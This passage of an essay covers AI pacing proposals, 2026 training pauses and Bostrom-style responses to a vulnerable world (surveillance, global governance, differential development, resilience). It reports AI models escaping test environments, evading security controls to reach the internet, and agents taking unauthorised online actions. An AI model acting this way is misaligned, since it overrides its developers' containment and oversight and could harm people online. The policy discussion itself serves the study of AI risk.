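Bostrom considers a voluntary pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new enforcement system and ends when a rival catches up. It would probably be short, since he puts the leader's advantage at a few months. A government moratorium could last longer but might exempt the military. An international ban could cover military work too, but if it were strictly enforced and lasted too long, there would be nowhere left to resume development. He thinks the United States and China might be able to agree to suspend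 large training runs temporarily and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres were idle.

A longer pause helps only if people use it well. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls to pause AI made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the timing models, he believes safety research has become much more productive, which is plausible but hard for outsiders to measure.

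### Slowing down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted governments to prepare for later coordination and did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

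AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. It suggests that the United States might start with domestic rules instead of waiting for an international agreement.

According to the AI Daily Brief, critics soon accused the signatories of seeking rules that would protect their own companies, of showing off their virtue and of being naive about China. They also pointed out that the companies could in theory stop the work themselves. In September, EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raised the question of whether the slowdown was a "strategic retreat". A company's commercial motive is a good reason to want independent checks on its warning, though it doesn't show that the warning is wrong.

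#### The pauses

Two companies have paused some AI training after safety incidents. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused part of its training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. Anthropic then temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, after its agents took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

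In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, limits on the pace of AI that companies in democracies would agree on with government support, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step. He did not use "pacing" to mean stopping, and he expected progress to still feel fast.

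Later that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around its security controls and reached the internet. The company later said the pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals were following similar standards, which is the racing problem that Armstrong and colleagues modelled.

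#### What has happened since October

In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR evaluate its models and safety practices. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). UNN also reported that Anthropic had recently suspended the public release of new frontier models.

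On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that, unlike the earlier pauses, this one did not follow an accident. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to making them safer and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. But *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reported that Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the delay.

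By Bostrom's figures, a six-week delay could be worthwhile. About seven million people, or 0.09% of the world's population, die in six weeks. Even if the delay postponed superintelligence by the full six weeks, and superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, the delay would save more existing people in expectation than it lost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.09 percentage points. If rivals reach superintelligence first anyway, the delay will lead to fewer deaths but also reduce the risk by less.

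Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. Amodei recommends a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. UNN attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to competition and pressure from investors, who had bought shares when the company was listed on the stock exchange that month.

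OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They suggest basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

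Amodei wants a law that lets regulators block dangerous training or releases, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards agreed among companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies and misses some improvements in reasoning.

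Neither company wants to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe.

The first reason would no longer apply if every country paused together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. thezvi also objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build superintelligence safely, or how the company would find out in time that it couldn't.

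## What could protect a vulnerable world, and what would it cost?

Delaying a dangerous technology gives people time, but they still have to use that time to build protection. Bostrom (2019) considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing, and global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two and thinks general protection would require much stronger policing and global governance.

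### Four ways to stabilise the world

Stopping all invention would prevent every black ball, but it is hardly possible, and Bostrom points out that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Giving up particular lines of research is more realistic. His example is laser isotope separation, which could enrich uranium with less energy and in smaller plants. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build.

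Changing motives works best when only a few actors matter. Two nuclear powers that got on as well as Finland and Sweden would have little to fear from each other, even if striking first were safe. Changing motives would do little about Type-1 technologies, which let a small group devastate civilisation. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of people willing to cause such devastation, would cut this risk by only 5% or 10%. This follows from treating each tenfold step in the number of attackers needed as about equally likely. Halving the residual moves it by only 0.3 of a tenfold step. If the uncertainty covers three steps, from one person to a thousand, halving prevents devastation in 0.3/3, or 10%, of cases. If it covers six steps, halving prevents it in 5%.

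A new technique may at first need special equipment, so that only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. In that case, vetting those people could lower the risk for a few years, until the technique became easier.

Preventive policing targets Type-1 dangers. The police would have to intercept anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, including people no punishment could deter. They would rarely need such powers against pollution, because emissions build up slowly and governments can punish polluters afterwards. Stronger policing might make war between states more likely. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

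Global governance is the remedy for dangers that come from states. An effective world authority could order every country to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could send inspectors to check that they had. It would also have to make every country police its own citizens, since a plague released in one country could kill people everywhere. Bostrom says a state that refused to do this, even to protect its citizens' privacy, would be like a failed state that shelters pirates.

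| Means | A few people can devastate civilisation (Type-1) | States are tempted to strike (Type-2a) | Millions each do slight harm (Type-2b) | A technology believed safe is not (Type-0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict technology | If someone sees the danger in time | If someone sees the danger in time | If someone sees the danger in time | If someone sees the danger in time |
| Change motives | Hardly | Could help a lot | Hardly | No |
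| Police preventively | Yes | No, and it may make things worse | Sometimes | No |
| Govern globally | Needed so that every state polices | Yes | Yes | Could hold back less careful developers |

Under the vulnerable world hypothesis, a world authority could be either a parliament of nations or a single superpower strong enough to impose its rules on everyone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it could make sense to prefer a path to superintelligence that gives some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use if a global catastrophe threatens. But such a lead could drive a rival to attack first, so pursuing it might cause the war it was meant to prevent.

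### The High-tech Panopticon

To show what very intensive policing might look like, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" that monitors everyone. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any cell without the prisoners knowing when. Each person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, a name Bostrom chose for its Orwellian sound. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI examines the wearer's hand movements and surroundings. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and both people and AI check for abuse by the officers.

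Bostrom does not estimate what universal surveillance would cost. He says that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. At that price, monitoring today's 8.2 billion people would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might then pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

He also argues that the capacity would have to exist before the danger appeared. Building such a system and winning support for it would take many years, but a laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to kill millions. Governments would then have days or even hours to respond. He doesn't trust them to act quickly even when they see a danger. During the Cold War, everyone knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, yet countries spent well over $10 trillion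 on nuclear arms and achieved only limited disarmament.

#### How reliable would it have to be?

If one person in a million belonged to the apocalyptic residual, the world would have about 8,200 such people. If each made one attempt, and a single success would kill billions, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 78,000 to have a 90% chance of stopping them all.

They would also arrest innocent people. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,200 plotters, that means 820,000 innocent prisoners. Even this ratio would require a system that wrongly picked out only one person in 10,000. At one in 1,000, 8.2 million innocent people would go to prison. Adjusting the system to miss fewer plotters would normally imprison more innocent people. Milder versions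 would keep suspects away from dangerous materials, or make only people on a watch list wear tags, but they would miss anyone the police had no reason to suspect.

### What the Panopticon could cost besides money

A government could build the system in advance and hardly use it. Bostrom calls this **turnkey totalitarianism**, because a later government would only have to switch the system on to gain total control. He concedes that building it creates that risk, even if the builders never intend it to be used that way. As safeguards, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system, and showing officials only the information they need. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. But a frightened government could also take over the careful project and remove its safeguards.

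People would lose freedom even under a well-meaning government. Those with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives could no longer hide from an intolerant majority, and others might stop saying anything controversial. People can now flee a bad regime, and other countries can show that a different system works better. Neither would be possible under a world government, so if it adopted a harmful ideology, that ideology could become locked in.

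*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall:

1. States have caused the disasters closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge killed about a fifth of Cambodia's.
2. The state could protect humanity only by staying in power, so it would have a reason to crush dissent. It would also suppress harmless new industries whose owners might become rivals.
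3. It would want powerful weapons for itself. It would also run an AI that watched everyone and could send armed officers after them, which would be extremely dangerous if people lost control of it.

The essay is right that a government with the power to prevent a disaster won't necessarily use it well. Many governments, for instance, subsidise fossil fuels despite knowing the harm these fuels cause. But the essay wrongly treats the Panopticon as Bostrom's plan, and the system wouldn't have to belong to one world state. Democracies could run national systems under a treaty, which would make a worldwide tyranny less likely but leave more gaps for an attacker.

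Ćirković adds that heavy surveillance could radicalise people and so enlarge the apocalyptic residual. A larger residual would matter little while the police caught nearly everyone in it, but a great deal if the surveillance system broke down.

Whether the Panopticon would be worth its risks depends on how likely a black ball is. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a Type-1 technology appears this century and would devastate civilisation, and that surveillance would prevent this nine times out of ten, removing nine percentage points of risk. If surveillance also added a nine-point risk of permanent tyranny, anyone who cares most about permanent losses would consider the added risk worse than the one removed. Survivors could probably rebuild after many of the disasters that meet Bostrom's threshold, but people might never be able to overthrow a tyranny that watched everyone.

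#### What Bostrom endorses

Bostrom says that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is stronger the more likely the hypothesis is. He does not recommend building the Panopticon, however. He discusses the reasons against only briefly, because they are already well known, and does not judge which side is stronger. He also says that the hypothesis supports policing only to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. He suggests that it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking dangerous materials, vetting laboratory staff and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, but warns that these would protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only temporarily.

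### Getting the defences first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, so that the protections arrive first. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces the idea to the school of Mo Zi in ancient China. Its members tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make aggression impractical.

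The principle can help even if people will eventually invent everything possible, because the order of invention still matters. Suppose a weapon would arrive five years before the defence against it. Delaying the weapon by a year and bringing the defence forward by a year would cut the dangerous gap to three years. Scientists sometimes say that if they don't develop something, someone else will. Bostrom replies that if their work really makes no difference to when the discovery happens, it is a waste of money and they should stop anyway.

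Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues argue in *Differential technology development* that governments can use some technologies to reduce the risks of others, either by defending against a dangerous technology or by replacing it. An earlier version of the paper gives low-emission technologies as a precedent, because governments have promoted them over more polluting alternatives.

Climate policy was easier in one respect because people already knew which technologies did the harm. The effects of new research can be harder to predict. In the 1920s, nobody could have said whether quantum mechanics would do more to protect people or to endanger them. Even an obvious defence can be dangerous. For example, a missile shield may tempt a rival to strike before the shield is ready.

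Many techniques are also dual-use, meaning they have both good and harmful uses. Cheaper ways to manufacture vaccines might make it easier to produce pathogens. If regulators can't separate the two uses, rules meant to keep people from making pathogens may also delay vaccines.

Competition creates a further problem for bans, because the most careful people are the most likely to obey them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* makes this objection to Bostrom using his own example of laser enrichment. An international ban might stop General Electric and Hitachi from using the method for power stations while North Korea kept developing it for weapons, which would favour the most dangerous users. The essay therefore argues for speeding up useful technologies rather than banning harmful ones, since even a badly chosen subsidy often produces something useful. A country can also pay for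 better air filters without its rivals' cooperation. But subsidies alone cannot help with weapons that have no possible defence, such as those Nielsen calls dominant recipes for ruin.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a decentralised version of the idea in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin calls his approach "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He wants people to develop defences quickly and to choose ones that work whoever is in power.

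Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, imagines how a pandemic in 2042 might be contained. Buildings already have good air filters, and within a day or so of scientists identifying the virus, people can update pocket devices to detect it in the air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months, without a lockdown. Partial compliance could be enough, as a made-up example shows. If each infected person would normally infect four others and clean air halves that to two, precautions that stop 60% of the remaining infections reduce it to 0.8, so each round of infections is smaller than the last.

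Buterin opposes central control partly because central authorities can create the danger themselves. He points to government-funded virus research that may have caused Covid-19, and to the World Health Organization's slowness to accept that the disease was airborne. Whatever the origin of the virus, a global authority's mistake affects more people than a city's.

Filters and tests defend against germs, but there may be no comparable defence against nuclear explosions. Some of the technologies Buterin favours are also dual-use. He hopes brain-computer interfaces will keep people in control of superintelligence, but Nielsen warns that these devices might both help against a hostile AI and create new opportunities for misuse.

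#### If there isn't enough time

Buterin says the most convincing objection came from AI safety researchers. They argue that if superintelligence might be only about six years away, people won't have time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the development of dangerous technologies.

He first proposes legal liability, which would make people pay for harm their AI does. He would start with users, who decide what the AI is for, and extend liability to the companies that make or offer it, since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security. Liability offers weak protection against the worst disasters, because no company could pay for a billion deaths and the courts might not survive.

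If liability weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three major international bodies all signed a permission every week. One permission would cover every machine, so no government could exempt its own.

The all-or-nothing rule would deal with much of the competition problem. But any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, which is a lot of central power for a proposal based on a philosophy of decentralisation. Hardware already in use would lack the chip, and a country that made its own hardware could leave it out. Buterin himself thinks that armed forces are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligence, and that safety rules exempt them by default.

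### Narrower safeguards

Governments don't have to solve the whole problem at once. Each of these measures attacks one or two of the argument's premises.

| Measure | What it attacks | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Misuse by someone (premise 3) | Incomplete |
| Pandemic defences | Lack of protection (4) and permanent loss (5) | The equipment exists, but few buildings and stockpiles have enough |
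| Controls on dangerous research | Rapid arrival of weapons (2) | The United States has barred federal funding for some work, but private work is largely outside the policy |
| Monitoring large AI computing clusters | Rapid arrival of weapons (2) | Some reporting rules, but no worldwide system |
| General resilience | Lack of protection (4) and permanent loss (5) | Scattered projects and little US federal action |

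**DNA screening** compares each order for synthetic DNA with a list of dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. A 2024 US framework covered purchases made with federal research money, and a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace it. An attacker could try to avoid screening by splitting an order among several companies, using a private machine or designing a sequence that resembles nothing on the list. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine. That would close the gap left by private machines, but it wouldn't help against new sequences, which superintelligence might design.

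**Pandemic defences** such as clean air and masks complement screening because they also work against unfamiliar germs. They could keep enough people alive to rebuild after an attack. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but left the rules for sharing germ samples and the resulting vaccines to further negotiations.

Controls on research can stop a danger before anyone has created it, and mirror life is the best example. But the July 2026 American policy mostly exempts design work done only on computers, which is the work AI is likely to help with first.

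**Monitoring computing power** is possible because the largest clusters need so much electricity and equipment that they are hard to hide. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission when they train a general-purpose model using more than a set amount of computing power. But in July 2026, the AI company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were still asking for help to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development internationally.

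Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, a cluster one twenty-seventh the size could produce models as good as today's best after three years. Buterin makes a similar objection to a proposed California law that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train, since the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a leading model for about $6 million. Monitoring can therefore only delay the spread of an ability.

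#### The case for resilience

Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should invest in resilience instead of relying on keeping powerful AI out of dangerous hands. Openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions would have to keep getting harsher, and governments might end up requiring licenses to publish models. They also warn that a single breakthrough that makes training cheaper could defeat a strategy that depends on one barrier.

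Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from computer security. Software that finds flaws far faster than people has been freely available for years, and defenders have used it to repair their own systems. The two concede that the change was painful, since for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They want similar help for schools, hospitals and power grids. Against biological attacks, they recommend better DNA screening, tracking dangerous materials, and having trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help to find the gaps.

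Several imperfect barriers can together give good protection. If three barriers each stop 80% of attacks independently, 0.8% of attacks (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) will get through all three. But barriers can share a weakness. A germ unlike any known one might evade both DNA screening and the tests that hospitals use to detect outbreaks.

Resilience is also hard to organise, because it requires legislators, many agencies and thousands of local bodies to do their part. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this, and say that even widely supported steps, such as requiring AI companies to be more transparent, had not led to concrete federal action. They think this difficulty makes bans look attractive, since a president can impose one alone.

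Kapoor and Narayanan's case is strong for cyberattacks and most diseases, where people can learn from the first attack. It is much weaker for a weapon that could kill most people in a single use, because few would be left to learn. Even then, the extra months that restrictions provide could be valuable if people used them to strengthen their defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

### Do open societies cope better with unknown dangers?

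*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that free, fast-growing societies are the best protection against dangers nobody can foresee. Many people in these societies try different solutions at once, so someone is more likely to find one that works. If a company backs the wrong technology, others can still develop the right one, but a world authority that makes the same mistake may forbid the research that would have corrected it.

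The essay also claims that faster progress is safer because it shortens the wait between a weapon and its defence. If premise 4 is right, faster progress won't shorten that wait, because it will speed up the defence less than the weapon.

The Soviet record on germ weapons supports the critics of control. The Soviet state watched its citizens far more closely than any democracy did, yet it broke the treaty that banned these weapons and hid the Sverdlovsk leak. By contrast, scientists who had hoped to build mirror life discussed the danger in public and persuaded their colleagues to stop.

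But openness also lets anyone read about a dangerous discovery. The Australian researchers who accidentally made mousepox far deadlier published their result, and anyone with the right skills could try to apply the method to a human virus. A free society could cope if the method took years to master or a vaccine was ready. It would have no good response if thousands of people could use the method at once and one success was enough to cause a disaster. Preventive policing might stop them, but only if the government had built the system years earlier, before anyone knew whether it would be needed.

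The choice is less stark for dangers that people can already describe. The essay accepts that modest international policing of the most dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons, could reduce risk with acceptable drawbacks, and Bostrom also suggests starting with limited measures. Both positions would allow some monitoring of the most dangerous materials without requiring everyone to wear a camera.
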